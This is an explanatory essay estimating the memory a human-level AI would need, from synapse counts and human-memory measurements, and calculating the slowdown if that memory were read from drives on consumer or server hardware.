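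A high enough peak rating does not prove that a machine could run a human-level AI, though it is often treated as proof. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep all its arithmetic units busy, and he warns that his figures alone are not enough to judge a particular computer. He also counts operations only for synapses that receive a spike, which in any given millisecond is at most one in a thousand. A chip that cannot skip the idle synapses would have to perform more operations than he counts. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he could not store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step.

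## Estimating how much memory is needed

Estimates of the memory a human-level AI needs differ by a factor of 80 million, from about 125 megabytes to the 10,000 terabytes (TB) that Izhikevich's brain-sized network would have filled. Most of the spread comes from disagreement about what to count. Counting the brain's synapses at one byte each gives 100 TB, while counting what a person has learned gives a few gigabytes (GB), which would fit on a phone. As with operations per second, neither figure is a minimum.

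### Counting synapses

Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses, about 10¹⁴, by the number of bits each can hold therefore gives an estimate of the memory needed. *Artificial Stupidity* assumes one bit per synapse, which gives 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 TB at eight bits per byte.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) worked out a figure from rat brains in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Many synapses sit on a spine, a tiny knob on the receiving neuron's dendrite, and stronger synapses have spines with bigger heads. The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. The block was about six thousandths of a millimetre across and contained 449 synapses.

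In a few places, the same output fibre touched the same dendrite twice. The two synapses in such a pair have had the same input and the same cell responding, so experience should have given them the same strength. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The researchers found ten usable pairs in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. The typical variation within a pair, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 8.3 per cent. When one fibre touched two different dendrites, the variation was 39 per cent.

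The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many distinct sizes fit into that range, the group spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer could tell neighbours apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception:

number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent still gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold matters little. The small number of pairs is a bigger weakness. The receiving cell also can't read all 4.7 bits at once, because synapses often fail to pass on a spike. The group calculated that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten must average over about 1,300 spikes to settle on so precise a size, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second.

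Several of the same researchers later analysed the rat data in another way. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted 288 spine heads into bins as wide as the typical variation within a pair, which they now put at 12 per cent. The spines filled 24 bins. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.59 bits, but with the actual distribution it holds 4.1. This agrees with the earlier figure, which shows that the statistical method makes little difference, but it is not evidence about other brains or regions. An earlier preprint, *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (2022), reports that the number of bits varies within the hippocampus and with the lasting strengthening of synapses through use.

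The figure may be lower for human brains. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published measurements from several mammals, including people. They found 2 to 3 bits in a spine's volume or surface area and 4 to 5 bits in its length. Their results depend on how much variation in size they treat as noise. The higher figure for length may also include variation that stores no information, since the lengths of the spine necks in Bartol's pairs did not match well.

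With 10¹⁴ synapses, storing 2 bits per synapse takes 25 TB, and storing 4.7 bits takes 59 TB. The number of synapses could be as high as 10¹⁵, so it is at least as uncertain as the number of bits per synapse.

### What the synapse count leaves out

A program can't use a list of synapse strengths without a record of which neurons each synapse connects. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* considers separately how much information a synapse can store in its strength and in which neuron it targets. In each case, the limit is the logarithm of the number of possible strengths or targets. Specifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, nearly eight times as many as specifying the strength, so a complete list of targets would fill about 460 TB. Describing the synapses physically would take more memory. Nowinski (2024), in *On human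 nanoscale synaptome*, distinguishes a record of connections alone from one that adds each synapse's position and one that adds its size as well.

How much of the wiring a program would have to store depends on how much of it experience has changed. Izhikevich's program could regenerate its connections at every step because a rule had produced them, but connections altered by a person's life can't be regenerated from a rule. *Cellular computation and cognition* gives a wide range of estimates. A table with one bit for every possible connection between 10¹⁰ cortical neurons would need 10²⁰ bits, or 12.5 million TB, which the article calls absurd. If each neuron could only make or break connections with ten others, 10¹¹ bits, or 12.5 GB, would be enough. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* gives a formula for cases in between. In one pathway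 of the mouse hippocampus, where about 6 per cent of the possible connections exist, the formula implies that the pattern of connections can hold about 5.5 bits per existing connection. That is slightly more than Bartol's 4.7 bits for the strength of each connection.

The program also has to store each neuron's current state. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes that state with four variables. At four bytes each, 10¹¹ neurons need 1.6 TB, which is small next to 100 TB. But a synapse's response also depends on how recently it was active. If every synapse needs one more byte to record that, the total doubles.

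Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits stored in each may overestimate memory, because it assumes that every combination of strengths is possible and useful, as if each synapse were a separate memory cell. Neuroscientists have good methods for measuring the information in a network's firing, but according to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), they had none for the information in its connections. The paper develops one for a simple kind of network that recalls stored patterns.

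Some memory may also be stored outside the synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, lists evidence against the standard view that synapses store memory. Most spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, yet memories last far longer. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook proposes that neurons store memories through the way they read their genes, and describes part of this idea as speculation. If he is right, even a generous synapse count might leave out some of the brain's memory. Estimates based on what people can remember would be unaffected, since they don't depend on where the brain stores it.

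### Counting what a person knows

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, tried to measure the contents of memory directly, treating memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. In the experiments he reviewed, as described in Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to correct for lucky guesses, then divided the information retained by the time spent studying.

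Landauer found that people store about 2 bits per second in memory, whatever the material. Sixteen hours a day at that rate for 70 years comes to 3 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes, before any forgetting. He also measured how quickly people forget and worked out how much information they need for tasks that rely on memory. His estimates were all around 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), the same amount of storage that Turing thought would be enough for his imitation game.

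Merkle concluded that a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than people already had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. That goes further than Landauer's measurements allow. Merkle acknowledges that Landauer did not measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle, or the size of working memory. Landauer called a later paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). In 1986 he had speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than its contents require. If he was right, a machine with room only for the contents might lack this kind of recall, which makes them useful.

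A more recent argument leads to a similar number. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how fast people take in or act on information, and most are near 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first have to memorise which of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements it is in. One record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The 2018 champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards reached nearly 18 bits per second.

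Zheng and Meister calculate that a person taking in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, a little under 4 GB. They add 0.8 GB for the genome, as though each of its three billion bases separately controlled some feature of the brain. The total is about 5 GB, compared with the 50 TB they get by assigning 5 bits to each of 10¹⁴ synapses and rounding down.

The brain may absorb far more than people can report, since the eyes alone send in about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister answer this objection with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. The kittens saw a range of about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the full 180, a change that takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, to describe. The brain doesn't have to learn separate facts about each part of a scene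 because edges look much the same everywhere in it.

This is a good argument about how much information is learned, but not about how much memory is needed to store it. The kittens' brains altered a great many synapses to make a two-bit change. The rate of 10 bits per second also leaves out some information. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it measures how quickly a person settles the outcome of a given task. For a typist, it counts which key to press, but not slight differences in how hard they press it or anything else they pick up along the way, such as the feel of the keyboard. Zheng and Meister's own survey also includes faster activities, with 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. A century at 40 bits per second would come to 16 GB, which is still thousands of times less than the estimate from counting synapses.

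### From language models to 10 GB, and then 100

Byrnes reached his estimate by comparing people with GPT-3. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge that a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 GB at 32 bits each. Byrnes thought that quantisation, storing each parameter with fewer bits, could shrink it to 100 GB with little loss. He also guessed that the smaller model would still contain 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person has. That puts a person's knowledge of this kind at 1 GB, and multiplying by ten gives 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which he thought was too high if anything.

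The factor of 100 is the estimate's weak point. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* said that Byrnes was essentially assuming his conclusion, because he took for granted that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language requires. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience who read a draft, found the factor implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people are better at figuring out what they don't know how to do, and that this ability comes from how they learn rather than from a larger store of facts. He also asked what the missing hundreds of gigabytes could contain. He believes that programs that recognise speech, pick out objects in images or control robots at least decently would each compress to less than 1 GB.

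One commenter raised the case of Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory who was said to know 9,000 books almost word for word, along with whole telephone directories. At a megabyte per book, the books alone would take up 9 GB, nearly all of the 10 GB that Byrnes had estimated for a person's entire memory. Byrnes thought efficient compression would reduce this to about 3 GB, but phone books compress less well, and he couldn't rule out that Peek had stored much more detail than the words. Because of this case, he called his 10 GB limit "pretty shaky" and raised it to 100 GB.

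Byrnes chose 100 GB as a safety margin, and Peek's memory offers little support for a figure that high. At Zheng and Meister's one bit per character, the 9,000 books Peek reportedly memorized hold only about 1.1 GB, even if his recall was complete. Peek does pose a problem for their speed limit of 10 bits per second, since taking in that much text at that rate would have required 28 years of reading without sleep. At their higher figures for reading, it would have taken six to ten years. Zheng and Meister doubt that anyone has a photographic memory, because such people would win every memory contest, and the actual champions are no faster than the limit allows.

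Byrnes's revision to 100 GB matters for the machine he had in mind. His first figure, 10 GB, fits in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory, and the card could read all of it 100 times a second. He had used this to argue that memory bandwidth would not be a problem. At 100 GB, about three-quarters of the data has to go in slower storage. Adding the 16 GB of RAM that he took to be typical only brings the total to 40 GB. A desktop PC could hold all the data in 128 GB of RAM or on a drive, but the graphics chip would then have to wait for anything outside its own memory.

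Byrnes doesn't think this changes much, because a person uses only a small part of memory at any moment. He imagines Alice showing Bob a painting and asking whether it reminds him of anything. Bob can't think of anything until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he immediately sees the resemblance. If his brain searched all his memories several times a second, he wouldn't have needed the hint. So most of what people know seems to go unused until something prompts them to recall it, and a program that worked the same way could keep most of its knowledge in slower memory. Byrnes admits that this depends on how the program is designed.

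He may also have underestimated the short-term data. In a footnote he says that a program could store some information about the recent activity of each of the cortex's roughly 20 billion neurons and still stay within his 10 GB limit. Even one byte per neuron would take 20 GB. The claim holds only if the program doesn't track neurons individually, and Byrnes expects that a well-designed program wouldn't.

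For language models, at least, researchers can measure storage directly. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the figure only slightly. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on facts about invented people.

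At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold at most about 79 GB, which is close to Byrnes's guess of 100 GB for the compressed model. Storing 100 GB in a language model would take about 220 billion parameters at that rate, or 400 billion at 2 bits each. If a person knows 100 GB, each synapse in their brain stores less than a hundredth of a bit on average. If they know 10 GB, each stores about a thousandth.

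### Information content and storage capacity

Byrnes later said that his first version had been careless about the difference between information content, which is what a memory usefully holds, and storage capacity, which is the most it could hold. He gave the example of a language model with 100 billion random parameters that has trained on a single token, which has enormous capacity but almost no content. The synapse count is an estimate of the brain's capacity, while Landauer, Zheng and Meister, and Byrnes estimate its content. Both sets of numbers could therefore be right, which leaves open how much spare capacity a program needs.

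Critics in the comments gave several reasons to think human-level AI needs a lot of memory. One is that spare capacity helps with learning. The commenter AI_WAIFU suggested that brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models, but use far more connections than they need so that they can learn from less data. Byrnes came to accept something like this. He pictures the cortex as holding a small model of the world that a person believes, plus a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, each kept at a tiny credence in case evidence for it builds up. This would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one. They can discard the failed hypotheses after training.

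Extra memory can also reduce computation. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic gains no information by memorising the multiplication table, but answers faster. One commenter thought the brain might similarly have to store far more than it takes in, because it prepares its knowledge for later use. Another argued that the trade-off between memory and computation is unavoidable, and gave the example of a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can store the scene compactly, but must use all its parameters to compute a single point. A large look-up table needs much more memory, but finds the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain is like the table, and compressing its contents into 10 GB would greatly increase the number of operations.

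A computer engineer in the same discussion objected that shared knowledge still needs many copies. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches that all detect edges in their own part of the scene. They could in principle share one set of instructions, but the engineer said that each processing unit needs its own copy if they are to work at the same time. He estimated that the brain requires 68 TB, assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and one byte per synapse. He calculated that 48 data-centre chips could do the arithmetic but would have only about 5 per cent of the memory, so holding everything would take 960 chips and perhaps $50 million.

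Byrnes sees these copies as a reason to expect the brain to have many more synapses than it would need to store each fact once. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, so the brain may need 1,000 synapses to use one fact in 1,000 calculations, while a computer can store the fact once and fetch it 1,000 times. He also doubts that the brain's extra synapses save much computation, because GPT-3 is far more compact and yet needs fewer operations than the cortex, if a pass through it is equivalent to a human thought.

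The objections about computation and copies are much weaker if the AI is allowed to run slowly. A slow machine can process an image one patch at a time, using a single copy of the instructions. The engineer's objection was that this can't be done in real time. A slow machine can also recompute results instead of looking them up, but nobody has shown how many extra operations that would take, and too many would make the machine too slow to be useful.

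The argument about learning is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on speed. Byrnes believes that a human-level AI must keep learning while it runs, so it can't discard its unlikely hypotheses. He answers that updating them accounts for less than 1 per cent of the brain's activity, and that the rest could use a much smaller, compressed store. Both claims are guesses, but if they are right, a program would need a large memory that it seldom uses and a small one that it uses constantly, which would suit a PC with a big drive. Byrnes still says that one of the most likely ways he could be wrong is that his reasoning about memory is "deeply confused" and an AI would need 10 to 100 TB after all.

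Even that amount would not rule out the claim on storage grounds alone, since five ordinary 24 TB hard drives can hold a byte per synapse. The last column below lists the cheapest kind of hardware that would hold each estimated amount, ignoring how quickly a program could read the data.

| Estimate | Memory | Main assumption | Cheapest hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 125 MB | Only what memory tests detect; no physical skills | Any USB stick |
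| Zheng and Meister | 5 GB | 10 bits per second for 100 years, plus the whole genome | An 8 GB USB stick |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person about shared subjects | A 16 GB USB stick |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB | The same, with a margin for people like Peek | A 128 GB USB stick |
| One bit per synapse | 12.5 TB | 10¹⁴ independent synapses | One 24 TB hard drive |
| Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 TB | Every synapse is like those in a rat's hippocampus | Three 24 TB hard drives |
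| One byte per synapse | 100 TB | Eight bits cover the strength; a rule supplies the wiring | Five 24 TB hard drives |
| 4.7 bits plus a full list of targets | 520 TB | No rule can regenerate any of the wiring | 22 such drives |
| Izhikevich's network | 10,000 TB | The program stores every synapse instead of regenerating it | 417 such drives |

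## Calculating how slowly it would run from disk

A few hard drives can hold 100 terabytes, but the processor can't use any of that data until a drive delivers it. To work out the delay, the speed rule needs another term, because a drive can start only so many separate reads each second, however small they are. If a step of thought needs R separate reads and the machine can start Q of them per second, R/Q joins the times for arithmetic (N/F) and for moving bytes (B/W), and the step takes at least

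max(N/F, B/W, R/Q) seconds.

The rule uses the largest term instead of the sum because a well-written program can calculate with one batch of data while the drive fetches the next. A program that does these steps one after another takes up to three times as long. Chip designers draw the same rule as a graph, which *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* (2024) calls the chip's "roofline". Speed rises with the number of operations a program does per byte, until arithmetic becomes the limit. A program that works from disk usually does far too few operations per byte to reach that point.

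The calculations below assume a solid-state drive that reads 10 GB per second sequentially and does a million random reads per second. Real drives are a little faster. The manufacturers' ratings in the table come from Samsung (2025), StorageReview's *Micron 6600 ION 245TB SSD Review* and Blocks and Files' *Micron rolls out 276-layer SSD trio for speed, scale, and stability*.

| Drive | Largest capacity | Sequential reading | Random reads per second |
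|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 9100 PRO, for PCs | 8 TB | 14.8 GB/s | 2.2 million |
| Micron 6600 ION, for data centres | 245.76 TB | 13.7 GB/s | 1.78 million |
| Micron 9650, for data centres | 30.72 TB | 28 GB/s | 5.5 million |

StorageReview tested the 6600 ION and got 12.7 GB and 1.75 million random reads per second, close to the ratings. The rest of the computer may limit the speed, though. When the testers sent data from the drive straight to a graphics card, they never got more than about 6 GB per second. A customer who reviewed the 4 TB Samsung drive on Samsung's website measured 6 GB and 457,000 random reads per second on an older motherboard.

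A million random reads per second is also possible only if the program issues many reads at once. A single read from the 6600 ION takes about 100 microseconds, so a program that needs the result of each read to determine the next one gets only 10,000 reads per second.

### Three cases

The smaller memory is the 100 GB that Byrnes allows for everything a person knows. Reading it all from the drive takes 10 seconds. The slowdown depends on how often the AI has to read everything. At one pass per second of thought, the slowdown factor is 10. If each thought lasts 0.3 seconds, as Byrnes supposes, and needs its own pass, the factor is 33, and a day of thought takes about a month. A PC with 24 GB of graphics memory and 16 GB of RAM could keep 40 GB of the data there and read only the other 60 GB from the drive, which would cut the factor from 33 to 20.

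Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would need 100 TB. Reading all of it once for each second of thought would take 10,000 seconds, so one day of thought would take 27 years.

Even this estimate assumes that the program needs only one pass per second of thought. Brain cells affect each other within milliseconds, so a simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would need a thousand, and a day of thought would take 27,000 years. One pass per second would be enough for a different kind of program, such as an artificial neural network with 100 trillion one-byte parameters that uses each parameter once per second of thought.

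A brain simulation can avoid the thousand passes by fetching only the synapses of cells that fire. If 10¹¹ cells each fire once every ten seconds, there are 10¹⁰ spikes per second of thought. For each spike, the program needs the strengths of the cell's thousand or so outgoing synapses, which take up about a kilobyte and can be fetched in one read if the program stores them side by side. The total is 10¹³ bytes in 10¹⁰ separate reads. The drive could move that many bytes in 1,000 seconds, but it needs 10,000 seconds to do that many reads. Reading all 100 TB once would also take 10,000 seconds, so the program saves no time by fetching only a tenth of the data.

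| Data needed per second of thought | Arithmetic on an RTX 4090 | Moving the bytes | Separate reads | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB, read in full | 1.2 s | 10 s | Negligible | 10 |
| 100 TB, read in full | 1.2 s | 10,000 s | Negligible | 10,000 |
| Synapses of firing cells only | 1.2 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s | 10,000 |

The arithmetic column uses Byrnes's cautious figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second of thought. At a slowdown factor of 10,000, the machine needs only 10¹⁰ operations per second, less than the rated speed of a Raspberry Pi, so a better graphics card would barely speed up a 100 TB mind running from one drive.

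The calculation for firing cells depends heavily on their firing rate. At one spike per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the number of reads and the slowdown factor both rise tenfold. Storing the wiring matters much less, because although a full list of targets increases each cell's record from one kilobyte to about 5.6, a drive fetches several kilobytes at a time anyway. StorageReview measured 808,000 random 16-kilobyte reads per second, which would give a slowdown factor of about 12,000.

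### What changes the answer

The most direct remedy is to buy more drives and spread the data evenly across them, which divides both the transfer time and the reading time by the number of drives. Thirteen of Samsung's 8 TB drives hold 104 TB. Together they are rated at 192 GB per second and 29 million random reads per second, which would cut the slowdown to a factor of about 520 for reading everything and 350 for fetching firing cells. A day of thought would then take about a year and a half with the first method, or about a year with the second. The drives would have cost $13,000 when Samsung launched the 8 TB model in September 2025. In December 2026 Samsung listed it at $2,720, so the same set would cost about $35,000.

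A gaming PC can't connect 13 such drives at full speed, and an RTX 4090's connection to the rest of the PC carries only about 32 GB per second. Servers can hold more drives, and Micron describes one that fits 32 of its 245 TB drives. At their rated speeds, 32 drives would bring the slowdown factor down to around 200, but they may share a connection that is too slow to carry all their data. Micron calculates that 13 drives, each doing a million random reads per second, saturate a 400-gigabit network link. Reaching human speed would take about 1,800 of the fastest drives in the table if the program fetched only the data for firing cells, and about 3,600 if it read everything.

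Caching keeps the most-used data in RAM, which helps if the program uses some data much more than the rest. If nine in ten reads come from RAM, the drive handles only a tenth of the reads and the slowdown factor falls tenfold. But 128 GB of RAM holds only about 0.1% of 100 TB, so if all cells fired equally often, caching would avoid only about 0.1% of drive reads.

In 1987, Jim Gray and Gianfranco Putzolu calculated that data was worth the cost of keeping in RAM if a program used it at least once every five minutes. *Five-Minute Rule 40 Years Later* (Zhang and Mailthody, 2025) finds that the threshold has dropped to a few seconds for AI machines with drives built for very fast random reads. A slow mind would rarely use its data that often. At a slowdown factor of 10,000, a cell that fires once every ten seconds of thought needs its synapses about once every 28 hours, and even a cell that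 fires 100 times per second of thought needs them only every 100 seconds. The economic case for leaving the mind's memories on the drive therefore gets stronger as the mind runs more slowly.

Better data layout can help more than caching. If a program stores the synapses of ten cells that usually fire together in one place, one read can replace ten. The factor for firing cells then falls from 10,000 to 1,000, at which point bandwidth becomes the limit. StorageReview found that random reads of 64-kilobyte pieces were almost as fast as sequential reads. But it is difficult to know which cells will fire together, and each cell in the group that stays silent adds a kilobyte of useless data to the read.

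Overclock3D's *Micron ships the world’s "highest capacity" SSD* reports Micron's claim that its 245 TB drive has 58 times the total throughput, apparently compared with hard drives. Layout is critical on hard drives because a large one typically reads about 0.25 GB per second in sequence but only about 100 separate pieces per second. Reading 100 GB from one hard drive takes nearly seven minutes. Five of them could read 100 TB in 80,000 seconds, so if each second of thought needs one full read, a day of thought would take 219 years. Fetching only the firing cells would take far longer, about eight months for each second of thought. A program on hard drives should therefore read everything in order and ignore what it doesn't need.

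These calculations assume that the program only reads from the drives. Flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, wears out when a program rewrites it. Samsung guarantees the 8 TB drive for 4,800 TB of writing, or 600 full rewrites. If a program changed all its synapses once per second of thought and saved them each time, it would use up the guarantee on all 13 drives after about ten minutes of thought, which would take the drives a little over a week at their rated speeds. Micron makes a drive that can take about 109,000 full rewrites, or 30 hours of thought at the same rate, but the largest version holds only 1.92 TB.

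A real program would presumably change far fewer synapses. Saving 1 per cent of them each second would extend the ten minutes to about 17 hours, provided the program collected its changes in RAM and wrote them in long stretches. Scattered changes require much more writing because the 6600 ION manages its data in 16-kilobyte units, so changing a single byte can mean rewriting all 16 kilobytes. The drive is also rated for only 42,000 random writes per second, so a program that saved every record it fetched would have a slowdown factor of about 240,000.

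### Cannell's objection

Running from disk is an extreme case of a problem that affects nearly all computers, called the von Neumann bottleneck. Computers store data in one place and calculate in another, so they have to move every number between the two. The brain does not separate storage from calculation in this way.

The gap between computing speed and memory speed has widened as chips have improved. Google's second-generation AI chip could do 77 operations in the time one byte took to arrive from memory, according to figures in a talk by Hennessy. Its seventh-generation chip can do 312, because arithmetic became 50 times faster and memory only 12 times. Moving data also uses far more energy than arithmetic. Hennessy gives 1.1 picojoules for multiplying two 16-bit numbers and 1,300 to 2,600 for one access to memory outside the chip. A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies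 of scale in AI inference* attributes the speed gap to a flat chip's computing power growing with its area while its connections to the outside grow only with the length of its edge.

Jacob Cannell used this gap to argue against Byrnes in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He accepted 10¹⁴ synaptic signals per second as a reasonable estimate for the brain, but denied that an RTX 4090 could process them at human speed. The card is good at multiplying dense grids of numbers because it can use each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids, for example, takes two billion operations on two million numbers. Running a single brain is more like multiplying a grid by one column of numbers, which uses each number in the grid just once, so the card spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

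Cannell estimated that a brain-sized model would need to move about one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 moves 10¹² bytes per second, so he concluded that the model would need 100 cards. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would let the card work on complete grids instead, but he estimated that this would take 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousand times more than Byrnes allows.

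His 100 cards would have enough bandwidth but not enough memory. Together they have 2.4 TB, and storing one byte per synapse would take more than 4,000 cards. His figure also assumes one signal per synapse per second. At 0.1 signals per second, the rate Byrnes prefers, ten cards would have enough bandwidth.

Byrnes replied that bandwidth is plentiful because the program doesn't need to store 100 TB. He also thinks most memories stay inactive until something prompts them, as Bob's did before Alice's hint. If he is right, the drive is hardly an obstacle. Suppose a second of thought requires reading 1 per cent of a 100 GB store, in 10,000 pieces. The drive could read that gigabyte in a tenth of a second, so the AI could think at full human speed with most of its knowledge on disk. With a 100 TB store, reading 1 per cent would take 100 seconds for each second of thought.

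Cannell argued that the amount of information in the brain doesn't matter if compressing it makes the computation much harder. He argued that the brain's language areas do much the same computation as a language model but with a larger, sparser network. He also redid Byrnes's comparison of those areas with GPT-3, and got about 800 billion operations per thought for GPT-3 and between 300 billion and three trillion for the brain, so the estimates don't show which uses more.

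They mainly disagree about whether an AI could use compressed knowledge without much extra arithmetic, and neither has a program to test. Byrnes has become less sure. In 2024 he wrote that he now saw a specific reason for a doubt he previously couldn't explain: "maybe memory bandwidth is a huge constraint after all?" If it is, he expects researchers to find ways around it.

SanDisk has proposed high-bandwidth flash, which would combine the capacity of a solid-state drive with reading speeds like those of graphics memory, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, find that it could reduce the number of graphics chips a language model needs, but only if it sustains that reading speed and withstands many more rewrites. Because it is proposed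 hardware, it can't support a claim about computers people already own.

Cannell's objection weakens the slow version of the claim much less than it first appears to. A single card with enough memory would still run his brain-sized model at a hundredth of human speed. The much larger slowdown comes from the card not having enough memory, so the data has to be kept on a drive that is a hundred times slower.

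### Recomputing instead of storing

When reading is this slow, recomputing data can be quicker than fetching it. An RTX 4090 can do about 8,300 operations in the time the drive takes to deliver one byte, and 83 million in the time one random read takes. So if a program can rebuild a cell's thousand connections from a rule in fewer than 83 million operations, or about 83,000 per synapse, it should do that instead of reading them.

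It applies only to data that follows from something shorter, as Izhikevich's wiring did, and not to what a person has learned.

Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that recomputing can in principle reduce the memory needed for any computation of t steps to an amount proportional to √(t log t). For the previous 50 years, the best known figure had been t/log t, which is hardly less than t. The theorem is about multitape Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write on several long tapes and move along them one cell at a time.

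His method divides the computation into blocks of b steps. What happens in a block depends only on what a few earlier blocks left on the tapes. The simulation doesn't store those earlier results. It recomputes each one when needed, starting with the blocks that result depended on, and so on back to the start. These dependencies form a tree up to t/b levels high. The simulation reuses the same memory at every level, using a technique James Cook and Ian Mertz found in 2024. Storing a separate b-bit result at each level would take about t bits in all and save nothing. With their technique, the total is roughly b for the block itself plus (t/b) × log b to track the position in the tree. Choosing b to make these two amounts equal gives √(t log t).

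For a mind, the formula gives a surprisingly small amount of memory. A day of thought at 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps, so √(t log t) is about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3 GB, if the theorem's unstated constant is 1. But nobody can use this to run a mind on a small computer, for three reasons.

- **It takes far too long.** Each time the simulation uses Cook and Mertz's method on a block, it has to do a calculation that takes about 2ᵇ steps. For a day of thought, that is a number with about seven billion digits. Williams leaves open whether a faster version exists.
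- The 3 GB is working memory only. The theorem doesn't count the input, which the machine can reread whenever it likes. A mind's stored knowledge would be part of that input, so all of it would still have to be on the drive.
- Ordinary computers can jump to any address in memory, and Williams could not extend the result to all programs that do so. It does cover those whose pattern of reads and writes is easy to calculate in advance. A neural network that goes through all its parameters in a fixed order fits that description, but a brain simulation that fetches whichever cells have just fired does not.

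A later paper, *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026), reduces the free memory further by borrowing memory that is already full of other data and restoring it afterwards. This result is also about space and doesn't make the method practical. The theorem does rule out one objection to the claim, that a long computation must need working memory nearly in proportion to its length.

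### How slow is too slow

Whether a slowdown matters depends on the job. The table assumes the machine runs continuously. The exam in the table is the Putnam mathematics competition, one of Carlsmith's examples.

| Slowdown factor | A reply that takes a person two seconds | A five-minute conversation | A six-hour exam | A working year of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 seconds | 50 minutes | 2.5 days | 2.3 years |
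| 500 | 17 minutes | 42 hours | 4 months | 114 years |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 5 weeks | 7 years | 2,300 years |
| 1 million | 23 days | 9.5 years | 680 years | 228,000 years |

Slowed by a factor of 10, an AI could do most work that people now do by letter or email, but it couldn't look after a patient or hold a normal conversation. At 500, it could still be worth asking for a mathematical proof, because the problem wouldn't change while it worked. At 10,000, one machine would do less than nine hours of thinking in ten years. It could pass Turing's test only if the interrogator would wait five weeks. A person would have solved almost any problem long before it did.

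Some jobs slow down by less than the full factor because they mostly involve waiting for something else. A biologist might think for an hour about an experiment that then takes a month. If the thinking ran 500 times slower, the hour would become three weeks, and the whole cycle would take less than twice as long.

The owner of a slow machine could also move the program to faster drives as they came out. The Micron 9650 reads twice as fast as the model it replaced. If drives doubled in speed every four years, an owner who kept upgrading would finish a day of thought that would otherwise take 27 years in about ten.

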